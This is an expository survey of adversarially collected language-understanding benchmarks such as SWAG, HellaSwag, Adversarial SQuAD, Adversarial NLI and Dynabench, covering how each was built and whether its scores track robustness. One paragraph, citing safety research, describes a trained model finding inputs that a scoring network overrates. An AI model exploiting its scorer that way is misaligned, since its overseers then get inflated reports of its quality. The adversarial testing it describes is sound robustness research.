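# Adversarially collected language understanding tests as measures of robustness

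## Why test sets were built to defeat current models

An adversarially collected test set consists of labelled questions that a chosen language model answers wrongly but that people can answer correctly. Researchers built several such sets between 2019 and 2022 to measure robustness, which is a model's ability to stay accurate on inputs that differ from its training data, including inputs chosen to cause errors. For Adversarial NLI and on the web platform Dynabench, people wrote examples while watching a model's answers. For Adversarial GLUE, attack programs altered existing examples and people checked the results. The model that the writers or programs try to fool is called the adversary model, or the model in the loop. An evaluated model is any model that researchers later score on the finished set, whether or not it was the adversary.

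### The tasks and the models

Most of these tests use one of three tasks. One is natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints the example that guided the paid online workers who wrote SNLI, a large NLI dataset. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It leaves open whether "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", so that hypothesis is labelled "neutral".

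In extractive question answering, the answer is copied word for word from a given passage. For example, SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, includes a passage about John Elway leading the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in that game, and the system must extract "John Elway" from the passage. Answers are scored by exact match, which is the share identical to the reference answer, and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

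Sentiment classification labels a text as positive or negative, sometimes with neutral as a third option. "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" are both positive, but *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) offers the second as a variant likely to fool a simple system, which may treat "mad" as a negative word.

From 2018, the strongest systems on all three tasks were pretrained. In pretraining, a neural network learns from a huge body of unlabelled text, for instance by predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard early example. Its developers pretrained it on Wikipedia and books, and anyone could fine-tune a copy for NLI or question answering by adding little more than a simple classifier. A better pretrained network could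 therefore raise scores on a dozen tasks at once.

### Benchmarks that ran out of room

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) scores systems by their average across nine existing English datasets. These include MultiNLI, a natural language inference set whose premises come from ten kinds of source, such as fiction and government reports, and SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labelled for sentiment. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019, and estimates human performance at 87.1. By early July the top system had scored 88.4.

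Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built *SuperGLUE*, the successor to GLUE, from eight tasks on which BERT still did poorly. Their best BERT system scored 71.5, against 89.8 for people, and they expected the gaps to be hard to close. Less than two years later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) listed Microsoft's DeBERTa model at 90.3. By then, Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, counted all eight tasks as effectively saturated. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling, or to each other, that it no longer separates them.

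None of this showed that machines read as well as people. *DeBERTa* (2020) disclaims human-level understanding, and the human scores were weak baselines. Nangia and Bowman's workers learned each GLUE task from short instructions and 20 examples, while BERT trained on as many as 393,000. On a task about duplicate questions from the website Quora, BERT beat the workers comfortably with the full training set but fell below them with 1,000 examples, so part of its lead came from learning the dataset's labelling patterns. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, add that on most SuperGLUE tasks people answered only 100 items, which for one task was 3% of the test set, while systems answered the full set.

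Even if comparing models with humans is worthless, saturation is a practical problem because it makes further improvement harder to detect. Bowman and Dahl calculate that a test of a few thousand examples can usually detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy, which removes a twentieth of a model's errors. Going from 98% to 98.1% also removes a twentieth of the errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. Researchers could write much larger tests or much harder ones, and harder ones looked cheaper to produce.

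### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The other complaint was that high scores were misleading. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to guess NLI labels from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise there is nothing to infer from, so on a sound test the classifier should score near the 34% or 35% that comes from always guessing the most common label. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets.

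The clues came from the way people write under time pressure. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

which is high when a word turns up with a label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction, because negating the premise is the quickest way to contradict it. So did "cat", probably because so many of the source photographs showed dogs. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, and both appear in the example from the instructions. Even length helped: neutral hypotheses ran long, since workers tended to add a reason or a purpose.

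To measure how much full NLI models relied on these clues, the same researchers split each test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The clues inflated the overall score, but 72.7% is still far above chance, so the models were making some use of the premise.

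Deleting the easy items does not repair such a dataset. If an editor removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word is left in neutral and entailed hypotheses and signals those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, running a model during collection to flag examples that rely on overused tricks. The problem has persisted. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar giveaways in NLI data written by language models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction in SNLI.

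### Three ways to use a model against itself

**Adversarial filtering** starts from a pool of existing material and throws out what a model gets right, with no new writing by people. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used it for multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video: a woman sits down at a piano, and the right ending has her setting her fingers on the keys. A language model generated 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each context. The procedure then ran in a loop:

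1. Split the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a group of classifiers, which see only stylistic features such as length and word choice, to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers spot easily with ones from the pool that they rate as more plausible.
4. Repeat until accuracy falls close to chance.

People then removed wrong endings that were in fact reasonable. The goal has a formal version. A dataset D is adversarial for a type of model f when the average error

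I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ loss(f trained on D without example i, tested on example i)

is high, meaning that training on the rest of the data does not help with the example left out. People scored 88% on SWAG and existing models under 60%.

BERT soon passed 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% when they hid the context, and 60.4% when they also scrambled the words of each ending, compared with 25% for guessing. It had mostly learned to recognise machine-written prose, through traces too subtle for the original classifiers to detect. The team rebuilt the test with a better text generator, longer passages and BERT itself as the filter. People scored 95.6% on the new version and BERT scored 47.3%. An older model that played no part in the filtering fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3%. *HellaSwag* concludes that benchmarks have to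 evolve along with models.

**Writing against a model** means having people write the test examples. Bowman and Dahl count this as adversarial filtering too, but the two procedures can fail in different ways. An early version was the 2017 contest Build It Break It, The Language Edition, in which "builders" submitted systems and "breakers" studied the systems' outputs, then wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong.

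In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018; journal version 2019), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues had trivia enthusiasts write quiz questions while interacting live with a model. The interface showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words behind them. One writer, working on a question about Brahms, saw the system answer correctly from the English title of a piece and switched to the German title, and the system then answered incorrectly. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. In a trial, experienced players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of ordinary ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models did much worse. Transfer, in which an example built to fool one model also fools another, was mostly one-way. Questions aimed at a text-search system also fooled the neural networks, but questions aimed at a neural network had little effect on the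 search system.

In 2019, Dinan and colleagues used the build-and-break idea to make classifiers that detect offensive messages in dialogue more robust. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) cites that work as an inspiration for its own method, in which people wrote NLI hypotheses to fool successively stronger models.

Automated attacks edit existing examples. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced what became known as Adversarial SQuAD, which adds one distracting sentence to each passage. A program changes key words in the question, invents a false answer of the right type, and combines the two into a statement. Online workers then fix the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. In one example, the added sentence describes a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl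 XXXIV", and a leading model's answer changes from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Average F1 across sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to the attack keeping the worst result from up to five variants, so that an unrelated mistake on any one of them lowers the score. With a single random distractor, human scores fell only 3.4 points.

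Their definitions also reveal a problem with all the later test sets. Ordinary accuracy averages a model's score over examples x, while adversarial accuracy averages it over A(x, f), where A is the attack and f is the model under test. Because A depends on f, the attack is tailored to each model. A published test set contains fixed examples that beat one adversary model, so every later model is tested on questions chosen to defeat a different model.

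### Why anyone cared about the worst case

Ordinary test sets resemble the training data, so failing on a rare construction barely lowers the average score. Ettinger and colleagues point out that a system can ignore negation and still score nearly as well. In deployment, ignoring negation may have serious consequences. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue for collecting adversarial data because the worst case matters more than the average case if models are to run in critical systems that deal with people.

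Researchers in machine learning safety had reached a similar view by a different route. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) define robustness as resilience to adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events. They call for tests that go beyond tiny changes to an input, including attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. They also tie robustness to alignment, the problem of getting systems to pursue what people intend. Suppose one neural network scores the behaviour of another, which is trained to maximise that score. Training will tend to find inputs that the first network overrates, so good average accuracy offers little protection. The paper's examples come largely from malware detection, copyright filters and driving, so it applies to tests of sentence understanding by analogy.

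### Three claims to keep apart

If a model scores 45% on an adversarially collected test, the modest conclusion is that the test is hard. For the adversary model, this is nearly guaranteed because the questions were collected to defeat it. How other models score and whether people can answer the questions are therefore more informative.

A bolder claim is that the test will stay hard, which only the scores of later models can confirm or refute. Nie and colleagues hoped that repeated collection would keep their benchmark from saturating as earlier ones had. SWAG is a reason for caution, since its filter worked as designed against the models of its day but failed against the next one.

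The claim that matters most for safety is that a higher score means a more robust model. Bowman and Dahl's standard is that a clear gain on a valid benchmark should bring similar gains on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text. A test can stay hard for years without meeting this standard. Declerck and colleagues note that this could happen if the test's writers focus on a few weaknesses of the model they are trying to fool. A new model without those weaknesses could then score much higher while still failing as often as the old one everywhere else.

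## Adversarial NLI: how it was collected and what its three rounds recorded

Nie and colleagues, from Facebook AI Research and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, built Adversarial NLI (ANLI) in three rounds. In each round, they collected examples against a fixed adversary model, then trained a stronger model for the next round. They wanted a test that current models would fail and training data that would help later models pass it. Every item in the test set fooled an adversary model, but most items in the training set did not.

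### One round, step by step

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. For each one, the worker received a short passage as the premise and a target label, which required the hypothesis to be "definitely correct" given the passage, "definitely incorrect", or neither.

In one published example from round 1, the passage describes Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, and mentions the jobs he held before his assassination. The target label was entailment. The job then ran as follows:

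1. The writer submitted the hypothesis "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia."
2. The adversary model chose a label, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each of the three. It chose neutral, which was wrong, so the writer could stop. After a correct answer the writer would have had to try again with the same passage and label, up to a limit of 5 tries in round 1 and 10 in the later rounds.
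3. The writer justified the label and guessed at the cause of the error. Someone else must have killed an assassinated man, the writer argued, and the system had probably not recognised the phrase "laid waste".
4. Two other workers, the verifiers, judged the pair. Both chose entailment, which confirmed the error.

People usually lay waste to cities rather than editors, so the sentence is odd English, but its meaning is clear enough.

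Some items needed a third verifier. A round 2 passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer had to produce a contradiction and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the model labelled entailment. One verifier chose contradiction and another chose neutral. The third chose contradiction, so the item stayed. The team discarded items on which the verifiers could not agree. Occasionally two verifiers agreed on a label that differed from the writer's, and the team put those items in the training set only.

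Only confirmed errors could enter the test set or the development set, which researchers use for tuning and analysis. The remaining confirmed errors went into the training set, along with every hypothesis to which the model gave the writer's intended label. Nobody checked the labels of these correctly classified hypotheses, which made up about 71% of everything the writers produced in round 1 and 83% in each later round. The test set held the three labels in equal numbers and included items from "exclusive" writers, whose work the team kept out of the training data. The researchers then trained a new model on the enlarged training data and began the next round against it.

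Nie and colleagues measured agreement on the labels with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa for the development and test items was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, close to SNLI's 0.70. The comparison slightly favors ANLI, because the team had already removed the items that verifiers did not confirm.

### Three adversaries and the record they left

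The round 1 adversary was BERT-Large, fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI. The passages in that round came from Wikipedia and were 250 to 600 characters long.

For round 2 the team switched to RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook that keeps BERT's basic design but had much more pretraining. They fine-tuned it on the earlier data plus the round 1 training set and an NLI version of FEVER, a collection of factual claims matched with evidence from Wikipedia. They trained several copies from different random starting points, and the interface picked one at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

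Round 3 used RoBERTa again, with the round 2 data added to its training data. Besides Wikipedia, the passages now came from news, fiction, court and presidential debate transcripts, how-to articles and an older NLI dataset.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Passages | 2,100 | 2,700 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
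| Training items | 16,946 | 45,360 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Model error rate before checking | 29.5% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| Verified model error rate | 18.2% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per verified example, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

The verified model error rate is the share of written examples that fooled the adversary and whose labels other people confirmed. It fell from nearly one in five to less than one in ten. In rounds 2 and 3, verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. In the other half, the writer's label was wrong or disputable, and the model may well have been right. A test set of unchecked "errors" would therefore have contained many wrong or disputable labels.

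### What the error rates depend on

Nie and colleagues propose the verified error rate as a simple measure of a model's quality, as long as the writers stay equally skilled and the passages equally hard. Neither condition clearly held in ANLI, and several other things changed between rounds.

The effect of changing the passages is the easiest of these to see. Across all texts, the model's error rate rose slightly from round 2 to round 3, although the round 3 model had more training. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell from 8.0% to 6.9%. Writers found it easier to fool the model with the new kinds of text than with Wikipedia. The average time per verified example fell in round 3, and even on Wikipedia it was no longer than in round 2, although the paper describes both time and tries as rising with the rounds.

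The mean number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4, probably in part because the limit on tries changed. Writers were allowed only 5 tries in round 1, so the mean could not exceed 5, but were allowed 10 in later rounds. The median depends less on the limit, and it also rose, from 2 to 4, so fooling the model did become harder.

The team also raised the basic payment as the rounds became harder and added a bonus for each verified error. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of creating and checking an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Better pay may attract more patient writers, who could keep the error rate up against a stronger model.

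A later experiment held most of these things steady. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on the same ten passages, with 550 new hypotheses in each round. The rate at which writers fooled the adversary stayed roughly level when the model was fixed and fell when the researchers retrained it after each round. So the error rate tracks improvement in the model when the passages are constant. But it also varied between rounds against the fixed model, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to some workers being better at fooling it than others. A difference of half a point, like the one between ANLI's second and third rounds, is therefore very weak evidence by itself that one round's model was harder to fool than the other's.

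Even the large drop from round 1 to round 2 has more than one cause. RoBERTa fine-tuned only on SNLI and MultiNLI answered 47.6% of the round 1 test items correctly. BERT had failed all of these items by design, so replacing it with a better pretrained model corrected nearly half of the failures without any adversarial data. Adding FEVER and the round 1 training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 68.7%.

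### How the first models scored

The paper's main results are accuracies on each round's test set. The three labels are equally common, so guessing would score about 33%. In the table, "everything" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the training data from all three ANLI rounds, and "own" marks an adversary's score on the round in which writers were trying to fool it. XLNet, another large pretrained model from 2019, was never used as an adversary.

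| Model | Fine-tuning data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 (own) | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT | the same plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT | the same plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT | the same plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| BERT | everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
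| RoBERTa | the same plus FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 (own) | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa | the same plus FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (own) |
| RoBERTa | everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet | everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

The adversaries' scores on their own rounds, including BERT's zero, mostly reflect how the team chose the items. The RoBERTa adversaries scored about 20% rather than zero because each item had fooled one randomly chosen copy of the model, and another copy sometimes got it right. Their scores were still low, so most items did not depend on the quirks of a single training run.

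Training on a round's own data helped a great deal with that round but much less with the next. BERT is the fairest example because it was not the adversary in rounds 2 and 3. Its score on round 3 was 28.8% with no ANLI data, 29.3% after training on round 1, and 33.4% after training on rounds 1 and 2, which is about what guessing would give. Training on round 3's own data raised it to 46.1%. The new kinds of text in round 3 partly explain the small gains from earlier rounds, but a model that had learned to handle adversarial questions in general should have gained more from the more than 60,000 examples in those rounds.

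Adding ANLI to the training data did little harm to accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 92.6% on SNLI and 91.0% on MultiNLI, about the same as without ANLI. One RoBERTa version trained on earlier rounds reached 92.9% on SNLI, the best published result at the time. BERT lost about a point on MultiNLI.

### Weaknesses that models share, and weaknesses they do not

BERT scored a surprisingly low 28.9% and 28.8% on rounds 2 and 3, even though writers had aimed those rounds at RoBERTa. If the items had merely been too hard for BERT, it would have scored about 33%, as a guesser would. On a test of 1,000 items, guessing would rarely give a score more than three points from that figure. BERT scored lower because the items misled it, as they had misled RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues conclude from the adversary models' low scores that the writers had found weaknesses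 shared by a whole class of models.

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022) fine-tuned five large pretrained models on all the training data and compared their answers with each other and with the correct labels. The answers of four models, RoBERTa, XLNet, BART and ALBERT, correlated at 0.60 to 0.65 with each other but only 0.36 to 0.47 with the correct labels. Identical fine-tuning data may explain part of this agreement between models, so it should not all be attributed to common flaws in pretraining.

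The same table also contains clear signs of weaknesses specific to one model. With identical fine-tuning data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16.4 points on round 1, which was aimed at BERT, but by only 0.6 and 0.9 points on rounds 2 and 3, which were aimed at RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, which targeted neither model, RoBERTa led by about 5 points. In the setting without FEVER, BERT scored slightly higher than the best RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3. XLNet was behind RoBERTa on round 1 and MultiNLI but ahead on rounds 2 and 3, by 1.8 and 3.9 points.

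The gap is wider between each RoBERTa adversary and a BERT model trained on the same ANLI rounds. BERT scored 32.6% and 33.4% on rounds 2 and 3, while the adversaries scored 19.3% and 20.4%. This exaggerates the difference, since the team kept only items that RoBERTa had misclassified. Nie and colleagues nonetheless read the results as evidence that BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa have different weaknesses, perhaps because of their different pretraining texts, and suggest using a wider variety of adversaries in future rounds.

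An item that RoBERTa gets wrong will usually be hard for BERT too, but somewhat less so. Kiela and colleagues later judged that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically across models, so dependence on the adversary was probably not yet a big problem. That is fair if the aim is to show that the test was hard for every model, but it is less reassuring for ranking them, because the leading models were only a few points apart and the adversary's handicap was about as large as the differences between them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found the same mixed pattern in a small experiment on ANLI, where stronger adversaries lowered scores broadly but lowered the adversary's own score most.

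### How much of a score came from shortcuts

Nie and colleagues repeated the hypothesis-only test on ANLI. A RoBERTa model trained only on the hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI scored 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MultiNLI, far above chance, but only 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds of ANLI. As expected, the giveaways in the older datasets did not help on ANLI, because the adversary model had already learned them and a hypothesis that followed them would rarely have fooled it.

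However, ANLI's hypotheses also contained clues to the correct label. A model trained on all the data but shown only the hypothesis scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on rounds 1, 2 and 3. In the same set of experiments, the full model, which could also read the passage, scored 72.1%, 48.4% and 42.7%. Access to the passage raised accuracy by about 22 points on round 1 and 2 points on round 2, but did not raise it on round 3.

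To rule out poor training data as the cause of the low scores, the team trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, about 163,000 examples, and it scored about 86% on MultiNLI. BERT needed 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI to do equally well. The researchers conclude that the data was good and that the later test sets were too difficult. That seems right, but a score of 44% on round 3 was 11 points better than guessing, and a model could have gained all 11 without using the passage. Scores at that level could hardly distinguish a model that used the passage poorly from one that did not use it at all.

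If the same people write the training and test items, a model can also use their habits as a shortcut, such as a favourite way of producing contradictions. Test items from the exclusive writers, who wrote none of the training items, provide a check on this. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7% on the full ANLI test and 49.7% on the exclusive writers' items. XLNet scored 55.1% and 52.0%, and BERT scored 49.3% and 44.2%.

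Nie and colleagues call these differences small and conclude that models did not rely too much on individual style, but the results across training sets suggest that part of the gain from ANLI training was specific to the writers seen in training. Models with no ANLI training did about equally well on both groups. RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER scored 32.8% on the full test and 33.7% on the exclusive items, so the exclusive items were no harder. The gap opened only as models trained on more ANLI data. Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's score by 20.9 points on the full test but by 16.0 on the exclusive items. By that estimate, about a quarter of the gain came from familiarity with particular writers, and the rest carried over to new writers.

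### Did the training transfer to other tests?

The original paper's best evidence that models learned something general from ANLI comes from tests unrelated to its adversarial collection, the "hard" part of SNLI and the NLI stress tests. Researchers built the stress tests in 2018 using simple rules, with each test aimed at one known problem, such as negation or spelling errors.

All the new models did far better than the older systems reported by the tests' creators, but those systems were not pretrained in the same way. The more useful comparison is between RoBERTa trained with ANLI and RoBERTa trained without it. Adding ANLI raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 69.2% to 82.4%, on antonyms by 5 to 7 points, on items whose premise and hypothesis share many words by 6, and on negation by almost 5. Accuracy did not change on the length items, stayed at about 85% on the hard SNLI items,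 and fell by more than a point on misspelled text. The researchers had tuned every model on each test's development data, so none of the tests was entirely new to the models.

These gains show the value of ANLI as training material, but the same results suggest that a higher ANLI score may not identify a more robust model. When both models had trained on all the data, XLNet had the higher overall ANLI score, 55.1% against 53.7% for RoBERTa, but RoBERTa did better on the hard SNLI items and all six stress tests. Someone choosing between them for robustness would have picked XLNet based on ANLI and RoBERTa based on the other tests. XLNet's lead is too small to support a strong conclusion, but the reversal is what a handicap for RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3 would produce. ALBERT, which like XLNet never served as an adversary, later did better than both on those rounds, with scores of 58.6% and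 53.4% that Nie and colleagues list in the dataset's public repository.

### What kinds of inference fooled the models

An expert linguist first sorted 500 development items from each round by the reasoning they require. Williams and colleagues then extended this to all 3,200 development items, which took one expert several hundred hours. An item got a tag only if a person would need that kind of reasoning to reach the label, and it could have several tags. The main groups were:

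- numerical: dates, ages, counting and ordering
- basic: negation, conjunctions, comparisons, cause and effect, and relations between word meanings
- reference: working out what a pronoun or name refers to
- tricky: wordplay, changes of word order and meanings that a sentence implies without stating
- reasoning: outside facts or a judgement of what is plausible

A second expert tagged 300 items and agreed with the first on 72% of decisions about these main groups, compared with 50% expected by chance. Differences of a few points between rounds are therefore too small to interpret.

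Reasoning from outside the text was the most common category in every round, at 58% to 64% of items. In a typical round 3 example, a news item describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch and a crowd that chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the name. People find this obvious, since nobody chants a name they don't think they know, but the model labelled it neutral. Items that depend on implied meaning can be more debatable. In one short story, Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The hypothesis that he gave some of it is labelled a contradiction, and both verifiers agreed. The model chose entailment, which is correct in strict logic because anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it.

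The share of numerical items in each round is a good test of the theory behind repeated collection. In the cycle that Williams and colleagues expect, writers discover that the adversary is bad with numbers, the next adversary trains on their examples and improves, and writers then have to move on to something else. The figures appear to fit, since numerical items made up 40.8% of round 1, 38.5% of round 2 and 20.3% of round 3.

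Most of that decline came from a change in source texts. The opening lines of Wikipedia articles are full of dates, and round 3 brought in other kinds of text. Over all rounds, 39.7% of Wikipedia items are numerical, compared with only 3.5% of fiction items and 10.5% of how-to items. Rounds 1 and 2 supplied 2,000 of the 2,200 Wikipedia items in the development sets and averaged about 39.7%, so the 200 from round 3 must also have been roughly 40% numerical. Writers working from a Wikipedia passage therefore used numbers successfully as often against the third adversary as against the first. RoBERTa had become much better at the simple numerical stress test, but writers who could watch its answers still found plenty of numerical items that it got wrong.

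Basic inferences give the theory better support. They rose from 31.4% of items in round 1 to 41.2% in round 2, though both rounds used Wikipedia passages, and then to 50.2% in round 3. Word meanings and negation account for most of the rise. Nie and colleagues list the change of adversary, the people writing against it, and the random choice of passages as possible causes, and the data cannot separate them.

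### The hope that it would last

Nie and colleagues write that ANLI "was designed from first principles to last longer" than earlier benchmarks. They describe it as a moving target and say that if the existing rounds become too easy, "we will always be able to collect a new round." Facebook AI's public announcement, *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset* (2020), goes further and calls the task "impossible to saturate".

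The procedure can continue for as long as people can write questions that they can answer and the current model cannot, but later researchers mostly reported scores on the three published test sets, which are fixed. A better model could master those 3,200 questions. On round 1, BERT scored zero and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 47.6%, which had already shown how quickly a stronger pretrained model can make a round much easier.

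Fixed questions can also leak into training data. Nie and colleagues published the test sets with their labels, trusting other researchers not to tune on them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a study of corrupted test data, searched the pretraining data of the open model OLMo for ANLI. It reports finding the premises of 72% of round 1 items and 71% of round 2 items, as one would expect of text from Wikipedia, but only between 1% and 4% of the longer hypotheses.

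A few items are out of date. One round 2 passage describes the 2004 film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis, "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", counts as entailed because the writer wrote it in 2019. A model that uses the current year to work out the films' ages now gets it wrong.

Collecting a new round would fix such problems, but it would cost about a dollar per example, and probably more as models improve. Kiela and colleagues argue that the expense could be worthwhile if adversarial datasets last longer than ordinary ones. By 2021 they had started a fourth round with two different model architectures as adversaries, to keep the questions from fitting one model too closely.

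## Dynabench: repeated collection on a public platform

Facebook AI launched Dynabench on 24 September 2020 as a website where anyone could try to fool a current model. Researchers could use it to collect a further round of data without building their own software, and the one site could serve several tasks. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the launch announcement, compares an ordinary test to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions. It also promises that "the process cannot saturate". The site's FAQ was more modest, answering "Will this actually work?" with "We won't know until we try", as quoted in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI news item.

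### How a round worked

A writer opened a task in a web browser, read a passage if the task had one, typed an example and gave the correct answer. A live model responded almost immediately with its answer and the probability it gave to each label. The writer could then choose "inspect model" to see which words contributed most to that answer.

The launch announcement gives the example of a restaurant review that begins "The tacos are to die for!" and then says it "stinks" not to be able to return soon. People recognise this as praise, but a model may take "die" and "stinks" as signs of a negative review.

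Writers could explain why their label was correct and why the model had failed or, if it had answered correctly, why it might have failed. Other people then checked the examples that had fooled the model and, on some tasks, the rest as well. Each task had "owners", researchers who chose the adversary models and ran the rounds. Writers could be volunteers, linguists or paid workers from Mechanical Turk.

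Meta AI also said that a new round could start once newer models handled most or all of the examples that had fooled the old ones. Those newer models would then become the adversaries, so the test would stay difficult only if someone kept starting new rounds.

### The error rates of the first four tasks

Kiela and colleagues summarise each task with the same verified model error rate as in ANLI, confirmed errors divided by all examples written:

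| Task | Verified model error rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |

They take these rates as clear evidence that language understanding is far from solved, but warn against comparing them across tasks because the interfaces and models differed.

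The NLI figure is puzzling because the task's first three rounds are ANLI, for which Nie and colleagues reported an overall confirmed-error rate of 9.52%. ANLI has 169,265 examples, so the platform had added 1,029. Even if all of those were confirmed errors, the combined rate would be only about 10%.

The 33.24% most likely covers only the new round, because 342 errors out of 1,029 examples is 33.24%. Question answering fits the same pattern. Its first round, from an earlier project called Beat the AI, had 36,000 examples, which leaves 406 new ones, and 137 errors out of 406 is 33.74%. A percentage picked at random would match a whole number of errors this well about one time in ten for 1,029 examples and one time in 25 for 406, so two matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Kiela and colleagues do not explain the figures, and it is unclear whether the other two rates also cover only the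 latest round.

If this explanation is right, two of the four headline rates come from small batches, and the NLI rate rose from 8.6% in ANLI's third round to 33% in the fourth, although writers in the fourth round faced two model architectures instead of one. The passages and the interface had changed between 2019 and 2021, and probably the writers had too, but language models had not become four times worse. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than ordinary online workers did. The error rate is therefore a poor way to compare projects.

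### Four rounds of hate speech

The hate speech project completed four rounds, and its researchers also tested the resulting models on examples from outside the project. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) defines hate as abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. The researchers recruited and trained 20 annotators instead of using an open marketplace, because the subject was complex and the material could be distressing. In every round, the annotators tried to fool a RoBERTa model. The team trained the first model on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets, and added the new data to the training set after each round.

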